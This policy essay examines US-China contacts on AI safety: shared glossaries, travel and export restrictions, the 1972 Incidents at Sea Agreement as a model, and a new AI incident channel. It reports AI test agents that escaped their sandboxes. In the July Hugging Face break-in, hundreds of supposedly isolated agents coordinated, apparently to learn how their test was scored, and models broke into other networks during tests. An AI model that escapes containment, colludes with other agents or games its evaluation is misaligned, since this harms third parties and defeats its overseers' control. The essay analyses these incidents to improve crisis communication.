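No government is known to have adopted the AI glossary. The China Focus essay praises its precision on terms such as "frontier model", although the American half has no entry for that term. American officials can also write their own lists. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, is a plain-English guide for legislators and the public. American and European officials also produced a joint list, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, whose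 second edition added 13 terms and amended 24. The United States and China have left such joint work to private experts, though allies with an official mandate could evidently do it openly.

Official adoption matters less for entries in which the American experts quote the Pentagon. Those definitions are already official, so a Chinese officer can learn from them what an American officer probably means. But the American entry for loss of control cites no government document. The Chinese team based its entry for that term on a government framework, so official language has influenced the glossary in that case, but nobody has shown that the glossary has influenced official language.

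Writing the entries may have done more good than publishing them. Li reports that Chinese writers had no established definition of loss of control in AI, so the Chinese side had to work one out. People who have argued over that definition would know to ask an American colleague which meaning was intended, even if nobody read the glossary. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the participants understand each other better than experts who did not take part. If they do, that benefit would be lost when they retire.

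Printing the definitions separately at least keeps disagreements visible, whereas conference statements often hide them. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong, a member of the Chinese glossary group, describes scientists and officials from many countries nodding together at warnings about AI, but calls their consensus only apparent. The Tsinghua centre's Chinese summary of the article adds that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit their interests, but that this competition is also a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology.

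American and Chinese diplomats could easily agree on the term "autonomous weapons" while meaning different weapons. The American experts define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The Chinese team follows its government in dividing such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features, including that it kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop it once it has started. If the two governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons", a weapon could escape the ban under the Chinese definition by having an off switch, which most armies would want anyway.

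The promise Bessent reported in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, has the same weakness. A well-trained officer might study an area, judge an attack lawful, and launch a tested drone that picks its own targets there. This could meet the American experts' definition of meaningful human control but not the Chinese one, because nobody confirms each strike. If a badly informed officer instead pressed "confirm" at every prompt from the drone, that could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. Each government could therefore believe it had kept the promise and accuse the other of breaking it.

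## How have restrictions on scientific exchange affected AI safety contacts?

American and Chinese experts can only work out what the other side means by such a promise if their governments let them talk. Since 2018 both governments have made talking harder, mainly to stop technology and secrets from reaching the other side. Few of their rules mention AI safety, but many apply to people who work on it.

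### American rules

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. It charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from the American agencies that funded them, rather than with spying. Several of these cases collapsed, including one against MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2022. The department ended the programme a month later.

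In May 2020, President Trump signed a proclamation, still in force, that denies visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that help China use civilian research for its armed forces. The State Department doesn't publish a list of these institutions, so applicants may not know whether the ban applies to them.

Americans need a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. They can still meet people from these organisations and discuss published research, but sharing unpublished technical details can count as an export. In March 2025 the department listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to organise the 2024 Beijing meeting on red lines and belongs to China's AI Safety and Development Association.

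Research-security rules require American scientists to tell federal funders about their foreign jobs and grants. The SAFE Research Act would have gone much further by denying federal science funding to people who had recently worked with researchers at any of a large number of Chinese institutions. The House added it to a defence bill in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

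The two governments have also narrowed their own scientific cooperation. Their science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, lapsed on 27 August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. McKenzie (2024) reports in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that they renewed it that December for five years, but only for basic research. Beijing Review lists AI among the subjects the agreement now excludes. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* notes that earlier versions also encouraged work between universities, while the new one covers only work between governments. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) calls the exclusion of companies a mistake because companies are often more vulnerable than government bodies when relations are bad.

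Leaving AI out of the agreement does not make cooperation on AI illegal, and the two governments agreed on the incident channel without it. But the omission leaves AI specialists without some useful protections. Under the new text, neither government should arbitrarily detain people or ban them from leaving the country in connection with work under the agreement. An American engineer who went to Beijing to test AI models could not rely on that clause.

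### Chinese rules

China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules require a government assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad, and the term is broad. China Daily's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) describes a different set of rules for personal information, which requires organisations to notify the people concerned and get their separate consent.

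These rules could matter on the night of the bank attack. The American company might need the bank's logs to tell whether the agent was its own, and the logs would contain customers' details. In an emergency that threatens lives or property, Chinese rules relax some requirements for personal information, but not those for important data. The engineer in Beijing might therefore have to find an official who could approve the transfer before morning.

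In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them to use in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say whom they had met when they returned.

In 2026, China's advice on foreign travel became a requirement for some people in AI. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, says that certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval for any trip abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and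 children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk adds that this was not a blanket ban and that the number of families affected was unclear.

The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, which took effect on 15 September 2026, also allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export or technology rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism, 2026). It sets no time limit for such a ban, and officials need not tell the person about it if doing so could affect national security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the regulation, stress that a ban requires a violation and that nobody can be stopped just for having a certain job. But they also advise companies to consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled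 technology. A Chinese engineer would therefore have reason to worry about explaining at a workshop how an employer contains its AI agents.

Travel controls also make the remaining contacts less believable. In a reversed version of the bank attack, an agent from a Chinese company breaks into an American bank. A Chinese engineer calls to say it was an accident, but the American who answers knows that Beijing decides whether the engineer's children can go on holiday abroad. By the earlier calculation, the call makes no difference if the listener thinks there is more than a one in four chance that a hostile government could arrange it. Each new means of pressure Beijing has over its engineers makes the listener more likely to be that suspicious.

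### The conference dispute of 2026

A foundation in San Diego runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings for AI research. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook saying they would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database of these institutions. The database included Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

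The organisers withdrew the rule four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and took responsibility, explaining that after a miscommunication with its legal team, it had linked to a much wider set of restrictions than it had to follow. Its current rule, in *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and organisations on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals, and those affiliated with them. Most of the Chinese organisations in the database are not on that list.

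The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, responded to the rule by ending its funding for travel to NeurIPS. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the association's complaint that the rule brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Even after the apology, the association refused to count 2026 NeurIPS papers when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. Some contact continued, and the conference's 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

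The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that American companies find it harder to hire researchers from abroad under the Trump administration, while China is trying to attract them with a new visa for scientists and large grants. Even so, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China. China therefore has few American researchers, while the United States has many people who could understand a Chinese colleague in a crisis.

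### What researchers have measured

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues studied the effects of the China Initiative in *Caught in the Crossfire* (*PNAS*, 2023), using a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. There was also no earlier survey for comparison, and the scientists responded while the initiative's prosecutions were still in the news.

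In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied how scientists' output changed after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, using the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. Because both groups were used to international work, the comparison rules out many other explanations. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese ties became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure gave more weight to influential papers.

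*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, applied a similar method to CVs and publications. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent, which the study links to hostility towards them. These effects are real but not enormous, and neither study is about AI safety.

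Figures on joint AI papers are harder to interpret. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that US-China collaboration on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. But the pandemic stopped most travel the following year, and Chinese researchers have since published far more on their own. If China's output doubled from 1,000 papers to 2,000 while those written with Americans stayed at 200, the joint share would fall from 20 to 10 percent even if no one had ended a partnership.

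Mengye Ren of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told *The Wire China* that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the United States and China. *Wired* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. That was about 3 percent in both years, so such partnerships were uncommon but had not disappeared before the dispute of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for papers on AI safety.

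### Safety meetings that did or didn't happen

The evidence on AI safety contacts is anecdotal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the founder of a Chinese AI company cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing, and that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit of February 2025. That summit grew out of earlier ones on AI safety but covered many other topics. Liang rarely appears in public, so he may not have wanted to go.

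In July 2026, several Chinese technology companies refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that the advisers arrived as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. The companies had little to gain from the meeting and an obvious reason to be careful, and the case concerns politics more than AI safety.

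The best-documented change of venue also involved a general AI research conference. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. None of the five International Dialogues on AI Safety took place in the United States, but there is no public record that visa rules were the reason.

Some visits still go ahead. In October 2026, after China tightened its travel rules, a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that the delegation also met companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same.

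Concordia's visit fits the earlier pattern of policy specialists meeting more easily than the engineers who build the models. The rules have probably hurt contact between engineers most, since Beijing's travel controls target people at companies like DeepSeek. But engineers had so little contact before 2025 that a decline is hard to show. The documented cases may also understate the effect, because they leave out invitations that were never sent because a refusal was expected.

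### The case for the restrictions

Supporters of the restrictions argue that scientific exchange is unequal, because American universities publish most of their work and accept visitors from everywhere, while Beijing can decide what its scientists reveal. In an April 2026 letter to the State Department, the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that the United States cooperates more under its science agreement with China than under any other, even though China has a reputation for taking the benefits and denying them to its partners. The Washington Times (2024) describes a report by the House select committee on China, which concluded that research with American-funded scientists had advanced Chinese work on hypersonic weapons, nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors.

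People also steal AI secrets. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI technology while setting up a business in China.

Safety work is especially risky to share because an engineer who explains how a company detects escaping agents also tells a hostile listener how an agent could avoid detection. Even an honest Chinese visitor may have to report the conversation at home. Officials can reschedule a cancelled meeting but cannot take back a leaked secret. The Cold War record also gives them little reason to expect friendships between scientists to restrain a government in a crisis, so on this view Washington would be taking a definite risk for an uncertain benefit.

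This is a strong argument for keeping model weights and training methods out of exchanges, but a weaker one against all contact. Linwei Ding was an employee, so a ban on scientific exchange would not have stopped him. The restrictions also keep Americans from learning about China, as happened after the 1999 Cox Report ended visits between the two countries' weapons laboratories. CSIS argues that cooperation gives Washington a better view of Chinese science, which matters more now that China leads in some fields.

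### What an exemption would have to specify

Supporters of contact can accept most of the security case for restrictions and still ask both governments to exempt a small amount of safety work. The United States has a model for such an exemption in space research. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China unless the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no security risk. In 2023 NASA used this exception to let American scientists apply to study moon samples that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

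NASA has to notify Congress 30 days in advance. *HR 5245*, a bill on the science agreement that the House passed in 2024, would have required 15 days' notice before a renewal. Such delays are reasonable for moon dust or a five-year agreement, but too long for a case like the bank's. An exemption that worked in such an emergency would need to settle several things beforehand.

| Obstacle | What the exemption would have to settle |
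|---|---|
| American visas and Chinese travel approval | Which engineers and substitutes can travel, with permission that lasts for a year or more |
| Export controls in both countries | Which unpublished details they can share, such as an agent's logs and the command that stops it, and which stay secret, such as model weights |
| Chinese data rules | Who can release a bank's logs at night, and which customer details they must remove first |
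| Research-security rules | That scientists who report their contacts will not lose grants or face charges for them |
| A breakdown in relations | Who can suspend the exemption, and whether calls about an incident already under way can continue |

The definition of "safety" would be the hardest part to write. A wide definition would let companies share work that makes models more capable. If it covered only the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest, the engineers could discuss how to report an escaped agent but not how to recognise one. A list of permitted subjects and documents would probably work better than a general definition, though officials would have to keep updating it.

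Both governments would have to agree to an exemption, because an engineer with an American visa still can't travel if Beijing won't let them leave. The incident channel gives the two governments an obvious occasion to agree on one, but neither has announced an exemption for the people who would use the channel.

Even a good exemption would fail if cautious people did not trust it. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". In 2013 NASA officials turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets, citing the law that restricts the agency's work with China. Frank Wolf, the congressman who had written the law, told them that it did not apply to such meetings, and NASA then let the astronomers register. An engineer who gets an urgent call from a Chinese colleague at night would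 need to have written confirmation already that the conversation is allowed.

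## Could the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement be a model for AI incidents?

From 1972, American and Soviet naval officers had this kind of written permission. When President Nixon visited Moscow that May, the US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It covers how the two navies' ships and aircraft should behave near each other and how officers should report incidents.

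By the late 1960s the American and Soviet navies were following each other so closely that their ships sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet destroyers on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* records that Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from political attention.

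### What the two navies agreed

| Articles | What they require |
|---|---|
| I and II | Captains follow the international rules for preventing collisions. |
| III | Ships keep clear of each other and of the other side's formations, and a ship that is watching another stays at a safe distance. Crews do not aim weapons at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights at its bridge. |
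| IV | Pilots approach the other side with great caution. They do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. |
| V | Ships signal before they launch or land aircraft, and aircraft show lights in the dark where feasible. |
| VI | Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft, and uses international signals more often to show what it intends. |
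| VII | The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés. |
| VIII | The agreement renews itself every three years, and either side can leave with six months' notice. |
| IX and X | Officers review the agreement every year, and a committee considers further measures. |

The ban on aiming weapons addresses much the same problem as the one in the attack on the bank. A captain who sees a gun turn towards the ship cannot tell whether the other crew is teasing or about to fire. If both navies stop aiming guns as a tease, the captain has much more reason to expect an attack when a gun is aimed at the ship, and can feel safer when none is.

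If a Soviet destroyer cut in front of an American supply ship, the American captain would signal to it, record what happened and report home. The US Navy would then give its account to the Soviet naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy in Washington. Soviet complaints went to the American attaché in Moscow. If the two navies still disagreed, their officers could go over the evidence together at the annual meeting. The first of these meetings led to a 1973 protocol in which, FAS explains, each side also promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

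The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships, although the committee was supposed to consider one. It also barely covers submarines, beyond requiring ships to signal when exercising with them. American and Soviet submarines kept following each other under water and sometimes collided.

### Did it work?

The usual figures are about 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. These are rough American figures, with no published Soviet count to check them against. The US Navy also decided which incidents were serious, and its standard could have changed over time. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He gave no numbers, but he was pursuing an aggressive naval strategy against the Soviet Union and had little reason to flatter Moscow.

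Relations were improving when the agreement began, so some of the early fall in incidents might have happened anyway. Lehman's praise is more useful evidence because it comes from the 1980s, when relations were very bad. In 1983 he said this part of the relationship was "getting better rather than worse". The two sides delayed the 1985 review after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but they held it later that year.

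The agreement's hardest early test came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Soviet and American fleets in the Mediterranean grew to about 150 ships between them, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. Soviet ships followed the American carriers and practised attacking them, which was at least close to what the agreement forbade. But there was no serious collision, and neither side fired. The agreement explains only part of this, since the captains had strong reasons to be careful anyway. It gave them a way to keep clear of each other while they prepared to fight, and they could use it without thinking any better of each other.

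The 1972 agreement was meant to prevent accidents and could do little about a collision that one government wanted. On 12 February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in the Black Sea, after the Americans had sailed into Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage that Moscow did not accept. The agreement covers only the high seas, and better seamanship would not have prevented the collisions because the Soviet captains had orders to push the ships out. The governments settled the legal dispute in September 1989 with a joint statement on the rules of passage.

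Scholars disagree somewhat about why the agreement worked. Sean Lynn-Jones, an American political scientist, emphasised in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that the rules were simple and useful to both navies, and that officers applied them without publicity. David Winkler, a naval historian who interviewed participants for *Cold War at Sea* (2000), gives more attention to the professional respect that developed between the delegations, who dined together and showed each other round their ships.

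Personal ties can explain why the reviews went smoothly better than they can explain how ships behaved. Most of the captains who encountered each other at sea were following orders and had never met the officers who discussed their conduct. The friendships may have made those orders easier to enforce, because an admiral who had promised a Soviet colleague to look into a complaint would be embarrassed to return without an answer. American experience with China makes it easier to separate the effect of the meetings from the effects of the rules and the shared interest.

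### The same idea with China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea. The agreement set up meetings but contained no rules about how ships or aircraft should behave. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador at the time of the Hainan collision in April 2001, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. His first calls went unanswered, like those on the hotline. The two militaries used the consultations to discuss the collision that September, months after the American crew had gone home.

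In 2014 the two militaries signed a memorandum with rules for safe encounters between ships, and in 2015 they added a section on aircraft. But in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This count again comes from one side, and China blames the American flights.

The United States and China also held meetings and later agreed on rules, but they had much less success than the Americans and Soviets. The most likely reason is that Washington and Beijing want different things. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the open ocean, and both navies wanted to do it without losing a ship. American aircraft patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese aircraft patrol near America's, and Beijing wants the American patrols to stop. A Chinese pilot who flies dangerously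 close to an American aircraft may be trying to discourage the patrols, and a safety rule would work against that purpose.

China has also been willing to withhold the meetings. It cancelled the maritime consultations and two other sets of military talks in August 2022 because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The maritime consultations resumed in April 2024. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Russian magazine *Profil*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported in mid-November that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. The two militaries do not seem to have signed anything by early December.

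### What the AI channel has and lacks

The AI incident channel dates from the same summit, and the two governments have published little about it. The White House's fact sheet and the Chinese list of outcomes each contain one sentence on it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's sentence. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a New York speech on 10 November that either government could use the channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. ChinaTechNews.com quotes him as saying that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

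Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or how the recipient of an alert should respond. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche looks back to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the channel's two governments lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

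The naval agreement suggests a way to fill each of these gaps. It assigns the job of passing on reports to a post, the naval attaché, so the arrangement continues when an officer leaves. The threshold for reporting is low, since the navies exchange information about any collision and about other incidents. This is workable because an attaché's report is routine and causes no alarm. If the only way to report an AI incident is an emergency line between governments, officials will save it for disasters and it will go unused most years. The annual review requires each side to answer complaints, even those it ignored at the time.

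A low threshold would also bring in near misses such as the one involving the Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the mistaken report circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Nobody boarded the ship, so there was no emergency to call about. But the Chinese navy would have good reason to ask at an annual review whether American officers still act on such reports and how they check them, though Washington would probably hate being asked.

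### Earlier proposals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military technology, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), mainly with drones and uncrewed ships in mind. They suggested that states agree beforehand how such machines should behave near each other. When two crewed ships meet, each captain can guess what the other is thinking, but an uncrewed ship may do something that neither government intended. The proposal stays close to the 1972 agreement because an uncrewed ship still belongs to a navy and is visible to the other side.

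Later proposals are broader. A 2024 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, called for an "AI hotline" covering civilian as well as military systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing hotlines. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the 1998 maritime consultations as their model. They want the two governments to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards, with representatives from industry and cybersecurity. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. The maritime consultations have survived for nearly thirty years, with interruptions, but they were little use in 2001. Shared definitions, routine information sharing and notification procedures, which the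 consultations handled poorly or not at all, would therefore matter more than the proposal's resemblance to them.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, proposed a separate military hotline in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes the worry that one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the line to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Being able to say that it is still under investigation may be the most valuable, because that is often the only honest answer in the first few hours.

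### A notice about the July break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face shows what such a message would involve. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI admitted it five days later. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other during the test and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

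Suppose the victim had been a Chinese platform for sharing models. This is plausible, since another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during a test in June, according to EconoTimes. After OpenAI told the American government, Washington might send Beijing a message like the following, in which the times and the details of the damage are invented.

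| What Beijing needs to know | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| What happened | AI agents run by the American company OpenAI entered your platform's systems without permission during a test of an unreleased model. |
| Whether anyone ordered it | No US government agency ordered the intrusion. The company did not intend it. |
| How sure Washington is | The company has matched its records to the platform's public report. We do not know how many agents took part, and the number may rise. |
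| Whether it is over | The company stopped the test at 14:00 UTC on 20 July. If you see activity from the attached addresses after that time, tell us at once. |
| What the agents reached | They reached some internal files. We do not know whether they copied any. |
| What Beijing can check | We attach the addresses, the times of each connection and a list of the files. |
| What happens next | An engineer who can read the records is available at the number below, day and night. We will write again within 12 hours, even if we have learned nothing new. |

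During the crisis, the statement that nobody ordered the attack is the least useful line in the message, because Washington would write it whether or not it was true. The time at which the test stopped is more useful, because Chinese engineers can check whether the activity ended then. If it did, they know that Washington has found the right agents and can stop them, but not whether Washington wanted them there. Beijing can at least wait a few hours at little risk, which is close to the effect that better backups had in the earlier calculation.

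The line about numbers protects Washington from seeming dishonest later by admitting at the start that the facts will change. A July notice that mentioned a single agent would have looked like a lie in August, when METR counted hundreds. Soviet negotiators suspected a trick in January 1959, when the Americans revised the previous summer's findings about detecting nuclear tests, even though the Soviets had months to consider the revision.

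Washington could not have sent this notice on 16 July, because the American company had not yet said that the agents were its own. For five days, only the Chinese government would have had anything to report, and it would not have known whom to accuse. Bessent described a channel for alerts from the government whose models are involved. The victim's government would also need a way to ask, without making an accusation, whether anyone on the other side has lost control of an agent, and the other government would need to be obliged to reply.

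A less famous agreement provides a precedent for this. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which covers, among other things, interference with military command networks. Troops who detect interference that they think comes from the other side may tell the other side without having to prove it first. If the other side's troops find that they are the cause, they have to stop. This procedure would suit a case involving an escaped agent better than most of the naval rules would, although the 1989 agreement applies only to armed forces.

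American officials could also have decided that the July break-in fell below the threshold, because it did not threaten China's national security. Chinese officials might have decided the opposite when they saw American agents inside a platform used by their AI companies.

### Ships are easier

A naval officer can see a destroyer, read its hull number and photograph it, but an AI agent leaves traces in records that its operator or an intruder may have altered, and it can work through computers in a third country. The Incidents at Sea Agreement offers little help with this problem because it hardly covered submarines, the vessels that were hard to see. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes a similar point about arms control, contrasting missiles that inspectors can count with algorithms whose abilities are hard to discern.

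Companies could copy the naval signals by making their test agents carry a label that identifies the operator. Such a label would have shortened the five days in July if the agents had kept it. But an agent that has broken out of a test may drop its label, and a hostile government could put an American company's label on its own agents. A victim should therefore treat a label as a hint about whom to call first.

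Each destroyer's captain was also a state officer who had to obey the navy's rules and report to it. The agents in July belonged to a company, and its engineers had not ordered them to break in. A rule against entering other people's systems would not restrain an agent that has already ignored its limits. The rule would have to apply to the people who run the tests, for example by requiring them to cut the agents off from the internet and to tell their own government within hours if one escapes. The two governments would also need to trust each other's companies to report, and an American company that expects to be sued has reason to delay its report until it has consulted its lawyers.

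The naval agreement's advance notices could transfer to AI more easily. A company about to run a risky test could give a time window and a set of network addresses without describing the model or the test's purpose. As the Norwegian rocket incident showed, the warning would help only if it reached the people who monitor the networks. Companies may also fear that a rival would learn from the warning exactly when to look.

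American and Chinese interests are less balanced than those of the two navies were. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software broke into other companies' networks during tests. No Chinese company is known to have made a similar disclosure, though Chinese agents may have escaped without anyone announcing it. For now, an agreement to report such incidents would mostly require Americans to disclose theirs to Chinese officials. Washington might still want one, since this kind of crisis is more likely to begin with an unexplained American intrusion. Beijing would have more reason to accept the same duties if it expected Chinese agents to escape as well. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control, which suggests that Chinese officials are already considering that possibility.

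## Who should take part in peacetime contacts, and in what format?

Naval officers could run the Incidents at Sea Agreement by themselves because they commanded the ships. With AI, the people who could stop an escaped agent are not the ones who would decide whether to retaliate. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries.

### Whom to invite

| Participants | What they could do in a crisis | Main weakness |
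|---|---|---|
| Company engineers | Read the logs and stop the agent | Need their employer's permission, and in China often the state's |
| Government model testers | Question a company's account of what happened | Cannot order a company or a ministry to act |
| Academics | Explain how such accidents happen | Have no access to the logs |
| Former officials | Reach a minister | Their contacts go out of date |
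| Military officers | Say how their forces might read an event | May stay away when relations worsen |

Government testers seem to be natural counterparts, though the two countries organise them differently. The United States has a single testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). China's AI Safety and Development Association does no testing itself, but several of its members do. The American centre is also politically exposed. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because Burns had worked for Anthropic. If having worked for an AI company disqualifies people, Washington will struggle to find testers who know how the companies run their agents.

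The best evidence on including military officers comes from a dialogue on nuclear weapons that American and Chinese experts held from 2004 to 2019. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, counts 22 meetings of scholars, former officials, and serving officials and officers attending in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, recall that officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually presented papers at the table. Those papers gave Americans a rare view of the force's thinking. But none of its officers came to the last meeting, so a contact meant for emergencies should be able to work without them.

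Evidence from other dialogues supports including a mix of participants. Carstarphen and Shapiro (2016), in *USIP Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer*, reviewed 105 projects that the United States Institute of Peace had funded. The successful ones more often combined several kinds of participants and levels of leadership, and the best had planned from the start how to influence people outside the dialogue. Some expert groups produced sound policy ideas that had no visible effect because nobody in the group could reach a leader. The findings rely heavily on the projects' own reports, and many of the projects dealt with violence between communities, so the review is only a rough guide to relations between superpowers.

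Herman Kraft argues that participants close to a government have more influence but think less critically, as cited in *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023). *Track 2 Dialogues* also describes Cuhadar's comparison of four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian processes. Ideas that reached only one of the two governments did little for the negotiations, however close the participants were to the leaders. AI contacts could easily fail in this way, since Chinese institutes seem to find it easier than American ones to pass ideas to officials.

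### Regulars and newcomers

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the nuclear experts needed three to five years to become comfortable with each other. After that, Chinese participants would say that Beijing was reviewing a subject, and sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. A narrower subject may take less time. NTI (2026) reports that discussions between American and Chinese experts on preventing mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons had deepened after a year.

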